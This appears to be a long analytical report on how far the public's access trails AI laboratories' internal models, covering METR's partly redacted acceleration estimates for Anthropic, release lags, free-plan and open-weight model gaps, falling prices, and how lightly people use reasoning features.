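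Later models' scores can distinguish a steeper trend from a single jump, because the gap above the old trend line keeps growing only if the trend is steeper. The gap did not grow between Mythos Preview in early April and Model 2 in mid-July. The score rose 3.9 points in those 99 days, or about 14 points a year, slightly less than the old rate. The evidence for a steeper trend must therefore come mainly from Models 3 and 4.

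The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR added the newer internal models and estimated 1.9. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it estimated 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. It also said that a change of slope now fit its scores better than the single jump it had previously reported.

The estimates of 1.88 and 1.9 both use Anthropic's index and largely the same models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would give. It does mean that METR is not the only source for its headline number.

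### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

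Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material either one covers.

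The redactions weaken the claim about causes much more than the claim about speed. Readers can examine the acceleration using the AECI scores Anthropic has published, but they have to take the reasoning behind the 80% on trust. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

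An earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, shows how different public and private accounts can be. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

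The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions if the pace doubles. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why "12 times as productive" is weak evidence

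According to the assessment, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model said in informal polls on the company's Slack that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, in its May review of the company's February risk report, for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a survey from the time of Mythos Preview, asking exactly what the question was and how long people had spent on it.

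People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with AI tools, which is rare at Anthropic, so the polls may not be wrong in the same way, but the experiment still shows that people can sincerely mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

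A more basic problem is that one employee's productivity is not the company's speed. Kwa shows how a gain shrinks between the two. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the researcher's total output then rises by a factor of

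8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Research also needs computation for experiments, and making staff more productive does not increase the supply. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed-up in research is the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, the 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8.

Under the same rule, a real twelvefold gain would produce a speed-up of about 3.9 times, above the top of METR's range. A gain of only about 3.5 times per researcher would double the company's pace. Either the staff are overestimating, or the rule is wrong, or some of the gain hasn't yet shown up in finished models. In any case, the benchmark scores are a much better guide to how far ahead the internal models are.

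### Why laboratories wait, and why they release

Safety testing takes time, but probably not months. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. Several outside groups can test at once, as METR, the AI Security Institute and Frontier Design did before the release of Fable 5.2. Testing of this length could account for a few weeks of the lags in the table.

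Cost was a larger obstacle for Mythos. According to the leaked drafts, the model was very expensive to run, and Anthropic was trying to make it much more efficient before any general release. A laboratory can accept that expense for its own most valuable work long before it can sell the model to millions of people.

The other reason given in the drafts was misuse. They described Mythos as far ahead of any other model at hacking, and warned that such models could outpace defenders. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. An Epoch AI review in June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, partly supported this caution. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A model can therefore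 be an ordinary advance overall but a large one in a single dangerous skill, and the risk from that skill may determine when it is released to everyone else.

An unreleased model also gives its owner a commercial advantage. Anthropic used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agents and data generation, all of which can help build the next model. Once a model is public, rivals can use it for the same purposes and study its answers. Anthropic has not given this as a reason for withholding a model, though its defence of the redactions shows it worries about helping competitors.

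It is less clear why Anthropic did not release Model 2. The company may simply have decided that a gain of 1.5 points did not justify the work of a launch when Model 3 was only weeks away. Xataka says Anthropic considered the model too powerful to release, but Anthropic rated the overall risk as low and found the model no worse aligned than Mythos 5, whose sibling was already on sale. Anthropic had also skipped part of its usual testing because it had no plan to release the model.

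But competition pushes laboratories to release their best models quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* notes that Fable 5.2 came soon after Google's Gemini 4 and shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut. A company that holds back its best model at such a time lets customers and investors compare its second best with a rival's latest. The pressure seems strong. KSL reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic still released both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within two months.

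### One model in two versions

A laboratory can reduce the conflict between caution and competition by releasing a model with different limits for different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone on a paid plan can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use it.

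When a request to Fable 5.2 triggers the cybersecurity safeguards, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5.2 should still handle the carpenter's tax appeal, but a shopkeeper who asks it to probe their own website for weaknesses may get the older model, and is unlikely to qualify for Mythos. The lag behind the laboratories' own models is therefore close to zero for most questions Fable's users ask and much longer for a few.

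Even Mythos customers did not get everything Anthropic had. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the company deliberately weakened version 5.2 at AI research to keep its estimated speed-up below the policy's threshold of 2. The evidence is circumstantial, because although the early version of Model 3 was better at AI research, two versions of a model can differ unintentionally. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold anyway, because of what it expected from future models.

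### More computation for the same model

Laboratories would keep an advantage even if they released every model on the day they finished it, because they can afford to run it at a much larger scale. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says they use "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. He gives no source, so the figure is best treated as a guess. A company's spending on running AI agents, which METR saw at Anthropic, would be a good basis for a real estimate.

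In one documented project, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days. If 1,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked 192,000 hours in total. That total is 9,600 times the 20 hours a keen customer would use by running one agent for two and a half hours a day over the same period.

So a factor of 10,000 is possible for a showcase project, but not necessarily typical of Anthropic's staff. 10,000 times a $20 monthly subscription is $200,000, which would buy 5 billion output tokens at Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million. A laboratory might well spend that on an important experiment, but it is much less likely to spend that much on every employee every month.

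Unlike access to an internal model, extra computation is partly for sale. Any developer can pay for more agents, or use Fable 5.2's fast mode, which generates text up to two and a half times as quickly for twice the price. The laboratory's advantage over most customers here is its money and its knowledge of how to use a thousand agents.

The benefit is also far smaller than one would expect from the ratio. A large number of agents helps most when a job divides into many parts and a program can check each one, as with an operating system. The carpenter's job involves only one letter and a few years of receipts. A second agent might usefully check the sums, and a third might look for weak points in the argument, but there isn't enough work for a thousand.

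## How long until frontier performance is cheap, free or downloadable?

Many people can't use the best public models all day because they cost too much or their usage limits are too tight. They get the same performance later, when it reaches a free plan, a lower price or a downloadable model. In 2026 this usually took between four months and a little over a year.

The table compares the date each model arrived with the date the frontier first reached the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores come from the data Epoch AI used in September.

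| Model and route | Arrived | ECI score | Frontier first reached that score | Lag on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, default in ChatGPT | 5 May 2026 | 143.6 | 31 March 2025 | 13 months |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, free default in ChatGPT | about 7 August 2026 | 156.2 | 5 February 2026 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6, open weights | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, open weights | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 March 2026 | 4 months |
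| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, home computer | 14 April 2026 | 145.0 | 16 April 2025 | 12 months |

The lag keeps growing after a model arrives, because the frontier moves on while the model stays the same.

### Free and paid plans in ChatGPT

*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, OpenAI's announcement of 5 May 2026, describes Instant as the model that hundreds of millions of people use every day. Instant scored about the same as the best public model available 13 months earlier. Allowing for the uncertainty in Instant's score, the lag was between 13 and 17 months.

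GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released twelve days earlier, scored 161.7, about 18 points higher. A gap of that size is the difference between expected scores of 20% and 92% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and between 20% and 52% on the shallower WeirdML.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* sets out who could use each version in June.

| Plan | Best model the customer could select | ECI score | Main limits |
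|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5.5 Instant | 143.6 | A variable allowance every 5 hours |
| Go | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 158.7 | 10 Thinking messages every 5 hours |
| Plus | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 158.7 | 160 Instant messages every 3 hours, then a smaller model |
| Pro, Business, Enterprise, Edu | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Separate allowances for some models |

For $20 a month, a Plus customer could therefore use a model 3 points below the best one, a difference of less than three months at the current rate of progress. The free plan also limited Instant to about 16,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 12,000 words, half the limit on Plus. Improvements to personalisation began to reach Free and Go customers five weeks after the launch, and free answers drew on fewer past chats.

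The 13-month figure probably overstates the lag for hard questions. Instant could automatically pass a complex request to Thinking, and OpenAI described this switching as part of the default for all logged-in users. Some free users may therefore have received a nearly frontier-level answer without asking for it. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI moved Free and Go customers to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, and removed the limit on text chats the following week. The move to Luna cut the free plan's lag behind the frontier from 16 months to six.

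OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* shows that Free and Go customers still had Luna in December, while paying customers had moved to GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. By 5 December, Luna's lag had grown to ten months. The average from May to December was about eleven months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still showed the frontier on its trend line in November. If it has stayed there, the frontier is now almost 13 points above Luna.

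Luna's score may overstate the quality of the quick answers that most free users see. Epoch gives each model a single score, even if it tested the model at several thinking levels. Free users have to press a "Think" button to make Luna reason for longer. If not pressing it lowers the score by 4 or 5 points, as the comparison of early reasoning models suggested, the December lag is a little over a year.

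Go customers may be worse off than in June, when they could send a few messages to GPT-5.5 Thinking, which scored 2.5 points higher than Luna. Their Think button now uses only Luna. The free version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, offers the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, which scores 158.9, but the self-employed carpenter is unlikely to look there for help with a tax letter.

In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal prompts, Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. Sol, the flagship of the same family, did so 68% less often. If Instant made an error in 10 answers out of 100, Luna would do so in about 4 and Sol in about 3. So for the carpenter, moving from Instant to Luna probably reduced factual errors much more than moving on to Sol would.

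A $20 ChatGPT Plus plan still lets people avoid most of the wait for frontier performance. Plus customers can use GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode, and they are getting GPT-6.2 in ordinary chats. They can't choose the two highest thinking levels in those chats. The version of Astra offered in chats, GPT-6 Pro, requires a business plan or a Pro plan, which starts at $100.

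### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Luna could become the free default partly because companies can now deliver the same performance much more cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that it falls 13-fold a year.

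These rates can be turned into a waiting time. If the price falls by a factor of f each year, the number of years until it has fallen by a factor of k is

ln k ÷ ln f.

The same performance should therefore cost a tenth of today's price in about 11 months at Epoch's rate, or in 12 to 17 months at MIT's. In the earlier example, GPT-6.2 Astra used 80 cents' worth of thinking on one answer. If either trend continues, an answer of the same quality should cost 8 cents sometime between November 2027 and May 2028.

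An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But the study tracked the price per million tokens, and newer models often use many more tokens for each answer. MIT's researchers measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is closer to what a customer pays to get a job done. Epoch also warned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

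Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in prices. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch. If prices fall 13-fold a year, other causes must contribute a factor of almost 9. The MIT study attributes about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms and also mentions economic forces such as competition between sellers.

The best available model does not necessarily get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* points out that much of the recent improvement on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Someone who always wants the newest model may pay as much as before, or more, even though last year's performance now costs a small fraction of what it did.

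### Delays by region

People in some countries have had to wait even when they were willing to pay. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU.

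These delays hardly affected access to the frontier. The UK never had to wait for the model with the highest ECI score. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, though European developers could use the model from the first day. GPT-4, which Europeans could use instead, scored only 0.3 points lower.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Models that handle images, sound or video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable.

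In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public model in either place. GovAI now thinks US national security policy may be the larger barrier. It reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both the widely available Claude Fable and the restricted Mythos. A customer in Europe could therefore lose access to a frontier model overnight, rather than just wait ten weeks for one.

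### Open-weight models

A company can't take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) behind the best closed one from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Those two figures seem to conflict, because the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

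Epoch's definition of catching up mostly explains this. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores. If the open model beat an older frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted the open model as having plausibly caught up.

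That rule is generous, since an open model can pass it while losing 95% of the comparisons. It also makes the lag look shorter when the data are noisier. With fewer benchmark results, the scores would be less certain, so more past frontier models would count as matched even if the models were unchanged.

When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference of about a month is within the usual error of converting points into months. Four months is only when the data can no longer rule out that a downloadable model is as good as today's best, so six months is the better figure for someone who wants to know when one will be.

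The lag also varies widely between releases. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only 34 days after the frontier had reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, was seven and a half months behind. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by another Chinese company, Moonshot, was about four months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, similarly judged that K3 had cut the gap from a debated 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. It attributed R1's success to a quick switch to reasoning models, and K3's to steady work on data, algorithms and scale. If that is right, K3's short lag may be easier to repeat than R1's.

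It is hard to tell whether the gap has widened over the longer term, because Epoch AI's scores have changed. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, which it compared to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Those two models are only 3 points apart on Epoch's current scores, so a rise from 7 points to 8 means little.

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag also depends on how far Chinese labs are behind American ones. Epoch AI found that this gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its comparison includes both open and closed Chinese models.

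### Models that run at home

Most people can't run the strongest open-weight models on their own computers. Qwen3.8, one of the leading models that Artificial Analysis lists, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1,200 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent access to it from a company with suitable hardware, much as they would with a closed model.

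Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is a more realistic choice for a home computer. Its 35 billion parameters would take up about 18 gigabytes at the same compression, and it runs quickly because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Its score of 145.0 in April 2026 matched the frontier of 12 months earlier, though given the uncertainty in the score, the lag could be anywhere from 8 to 16 months.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single RTX 5090 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The newer result is at the long end of that range, but this does not show that home models have fallen further behind, because Epoch's study used several separate benchmarks instead of the ECI.

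Qwen 3.6 also scored 1.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI made its default three weeks later. That difference is too small to be reliable, but someone with a good gaming computer could apparently run a model at least about as good as the one free ChatGPT users got. Buying the computer for this purpose makes less sense, because Epoch put the price of the card at just under $2,500, which would pay for more than ten years of a $20-a-month subscription to much better models. The carpenter might still prefer a home model to avoid sending financial records to an AI company.

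### Whether open and small models are as good as their scores

All these lags are calculated from ECI scores, with no correction for the possibility that developers may tune open-weight models more heavily to public benchmarks. A private benchmark offers a partial check, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models were 4–6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on eight private ones. This four-month difference is equivalent to almost 5 ECI points. The comparison uses only about 110 data points, and the private benchmarks may also test different skills, so tuning to public benchmarks might not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a user who needs the skills tested by the private benchmarks would face the longer lag.

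Two later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* fall between the public and private figures. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a skill that developers are unlikely to have targeted. In October, the best open model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Together with the private benchmarks, these results suggest that open-weight models lag by six to ten months in practice, so four months is probably too short an estimate.

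The lag behind the models laboratories use internally is even longer. Epoch's comparison includes only models with enough public benchmark results, so it leaves out most internal models. Including Anthropic's internal models would add roughly six weeks to four months to the lag.

Epoch warned in its study of home computers that small open models may lag somewhat further behind the frontier in real use than measured, because developers are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks. If Qwen 3.6's score were 5 points lower, it would be about 140, a level the frontier passed in December 2024, and the model's lag at release would be 16 months instead of 12.

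Luna is also smaller than OpenAI's flagship, but it is closed, and the evidence for heavier tuning concerns open models. OpenAI's test of factual errors suggests that Luna's advantage over the old default is real, though OpenAI chose the prompts and did the scoring. In the worst case, Luna's score would be inflated by the same 5 points, and a free user who never pressed Think would lose another 4 or 5. That user would get roughly the performance of OpenAI's o3, which came out almost 20 months before December 2026.

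## How much of the available capability do people use?

Many people rarely use the strongest features in AI products they already have. Until August 2025, only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, and fewer than 1% of free users did. Companies' usage records show such differences in detail, but not what fraction of a model's capability goes unused. They are also a poor guide to what light users lose, because some tasks, such as finding a recipe, don't need ten minutes of reasoning.

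### Seven times as much thinking

The best-known figure comes from *Ending the Capability Overhang*, a January 2026 report in which OpenAI found that the power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user. The typical user is the median active Plus subscriber, and the power user is at the 95th percentile. OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT wrote for each subscriber in a month and called this the subscriber's use of "thinking capabilities".

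Each message from power users drew almost three times as much reasoning, and the rest of the gap implies that they sent about 2.4 times as many messages. The price of the plan can't explain the gap, because everyone in the comparison paid for the same one. OpenAI calls its estimate conservative because it leaves out customers on the more expensive Pro plan and people who use the models through the developer interface.

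Most products have a few very heavy users, and a ratio of seven is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose that use is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile is then

e^(1.645σ)

times the median, where σ is the spread of the bell curve. A ratio of seven gives a σ of about 1.18. The average subscriber then uses e^(σ²/2), or about twice, as much as the median subscriber, and the top 5% account for about a third of all the reasoning. The real distribution may differ, but this is a reasonable first guess.

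OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that frontier users use seven times as much intelligence as the average user (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but seven is the ratio to the median user. If average use is roughly twice the median, the ratio to the average would be about 3.5. OpenAI also found that its average employee used 15 times as much thinking as the typical Plus user. Under the same assumption, the ratio to the average Plus user would be 7 or 8.

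Romero (2026), in *The Problem of the 99%*, combined the sevenfold figure with ChatGPT's roughly 50 million paying customers. He concluded that about 2.5 million people get real value from ChatGPT and that everyone else's use is close to nothing by comparison. But the other 95% of subscribers would still account for two-thirds of the reasoning if the top 5% account for a third.

### What a count of tokens misses

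Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model did, not how much the user benefited. In its essay of 18 January, OpenAI nevertheless inferred that power users can produce more economically valuable work. Its main evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The features may save time, or people whose jobs suit AI may both use more features and save more time. The workers also estimated the savings themselves.

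Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, shows that the number of tokens a conversation uses is only loosely connected to its value. A short answer about whether two drugs interact, for example, can be very valuable. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that usually involve such work. Conversations matched to better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens, but there were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

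Token use also depends on the kind of output. Among work conversations, those that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Someone who builds apps therefore uses at least 15 times as many tokens per conversation as someone who asks for explanations. Differences in what people want could produce a sevenfold gap even if everyone got what they needed.

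More tokens can even be a sign of waste, as when GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a sixth as many.

OpenAI's commercial interest in the overhang is relevant to this figure too, since Osborne announced the report together with an expansion of the programme for governments, which sells a remedy for the overhang. Heavier use on a flat $20 plan costs OpenAI money, but it also gives customers a reason to move to a more expensive plan. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's interpretation, but not much of a reason to doubt the counts.

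### Differences between countries and companies

OpenAI compared more than 70 countries and found that Plus subscribers in the leading ones used three times as much thinking per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of richer countries.

The threefold gap partly reflects who subscribes in each country, so it doesn't show that Pakistanis in general use AI more deeply than Americans. People who pay $20 a month out of a lower income are probably unusually keen, as OpenAI acknowledges. In the March 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) describes the same effect with Claude, most of whose users are still technically minded early adopters in places where few people use it.

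Among businesses, the gap has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranked the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user. Firms in the top 10% generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle 10% in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June. The gap ranged from 5.3 times in manufacturing to 11.7 times in information and technology.

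Much of this growth probably reflects the spread of agents. By June, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced 64% of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT together generated for business customers, and an agent working alone on a long task writes far more than a chatbot answering a question. OpenAI also ranks the companies again every month, so the top tenth can change and the growth does not show a fixed group increasing its lead. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value.

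### When software chooses the model

The best evidence on why people use reasoning models so little comes from a change OpenAI made to ChatGPT. Before August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu. GPT-5 came with a router, software that estimated each question's difficulty and sent harder ones to a reasoning model. On 10 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted figures for the share of users who used reasoning models each day. Willison (2025) took them as a sign that few people had ever used the menu to move up from GPT-4o.

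| Group | Who chose | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users, before GPT-5 | The user | Users of reasoning models each day | Under 1% |
| Free ChatGPT users, August 2025 | Mostly the router | Users of reasoning models each day | 7% |
| ChatGPT Plus users, before GPT-5 | The user | Users of reasoning models each day | 7% |
| ChatGPT Plus users, August 2025 | The router or the user | Users of reasoning models each day | 24% |
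| Paying Claude.ai users, February 2026 | The user | Use of Opus, the strongest class | 51% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | The user, within the plan's limits | Conversations with Opus | 10% |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | The user, within the plan's limits | Sessions with Opus | 54% |

People's needs can't have changed much in three days, so lack of need does not fully explain the low figures from before the launch. Some people had been getting quick answers to the kind of questions that the router then selected for reasoning.

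This test does not isolate the router's effect, though. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI was raising the limits on reasoning at about the same time, which would have increased use even without a router. People also try new features after a big launch. Even with the router, 93% of free users got no reasoning on a given day, either because they asked nothing that needed it or because the router was limiting reasoning to save OpenAI money.

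OpenAI then partly reversed the experiment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of 11 December 2025 that ended automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan. They could still select reasoning manually. Six weeks later, OpenAI published its report on how little thinking people use, but the report's sevenfold figure covers only Plus subscribers, who kept automatic switching.

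The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives several reasons for the reversal. According to an unnamed source, fewer people used ChatGPT each day because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning also cost OpenAI more. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. If the source is right, some people did not want to wait minutes for a better answer, and a default can't change that preference. A figure for free users after December, when they had to choose for themselves again, would make this a much stronger test, but Altman's figures cover only the switch to the router.

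OpenAI has kept changing how automatic switching to reasoning works in ChatGPT. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces a notice of 17 March that moved the feature to a settings menu for paying customers. Free users got automatic switching back with GPT-5.5 Instant, but with Luna they have to press a button to get reasoning. How much reasoning free users get has depended at least as much on these decisions as on anything the users did.

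By contrast, Claude's paying customers used Opus 51% of the time in February 2026, even though Sonnet was their default. They also matched the model to the task to some extent, choosing Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and about 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that some of them learn to use Sonnet for simple tasks to avoid hitting usage limits.

This shows that many people will override a default. But Anthropic's percentage is hard to compare with Altman's figures, because it counts use instead of people, which gives heavy users more weight, and because Claude attracts many programmers. The 10% figure for chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) includes free accounts. If those accounts cannot use Opus, and half of paid use is still Opus, the two figures would be consistent if about a fifth of conversations came from paying customers.

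Extended thinking is a separate setting in Claude. In the spring of 2026, people had it on in 31% of work conversations that matched the lowest-paid third of occupations and 34% of those that matched the highest-paid third. If people turned it on mainly for difficult or valuable work, the difference would probably be wider.

### What people ask for

Most messages to ChatGPT have nothing to do with work. OpenAI's large study of conversations, *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that 73% of messages were unrelated to work in June 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, as Hart reports in *Here's who is actually using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the split between work and non-work messages followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover only accounts that individuals manage, so they leave out business plans and Codex, where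 much of the technical work now happens.

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages partly by whether the user is "asking" (seeking information or advice) or "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task). *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work, where asking is still the largest category.

Claude's usage records show a similar division. The most common results are explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%) in personal conversations, and documents and reports (20%) in work conversations. A much weaker model could therefore probably handle many personal requests, and counting reasoning tokens would make those users look as if they were missing out.

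People delegate much more in some products than in others. Writing a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic rates the autonomy that users give Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people giving Claude more autonomy on the same tasks, and the rest comes from a different mix of tasks.

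A gap of 0.26 points remains when Anthropic compares only conversations with Sonnet, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems plausible, although people who like to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code.

### How use changes with experience

People do more with AI as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened from October 2025 onwards. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages is better evidence than the doubling, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, and that total cannot fall. However, ChatGPT also improved during those months, which may explain some of the increase.

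Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, country and type of use.

Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better. They may also have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic could count them. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, so the measure could favour a style of writing that experienced users share. In any case, a gain of 3 to 5 points is modest.

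The experienced users were also less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds. OpenAI treats the move from asking to delegating as a sign of deeper use, but Anthropic's data suggest that people who know the product well often do more of the work themselves, at least in a chat window.

### Why people use so little

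People may use AI lightly because they don't need more, don't know what else they could do with it, find heavier use too expensive, distrust the answers, or work under rules that prevent heavier use. Usage records can distinguish some of these causes much better than others.

Cost can't explain much of the sevenfold gap among Plus subscribers, except where people ration their use to stay within a limit. It also can't explain why 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search, since their employers pay. Cost matters more on the free plan, where OpenAI bears it and limits what users get by default.

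Need clearly explains part of the difference. On 14 and 15 April 2026, as the American tax deadline arrived, requests to Claude about tax were about eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on the 16th. These people knew how to ask Claude about tax but had no reason to for most of the year. The carpenter might likewise be a light user until the letter from the tax office arrives.

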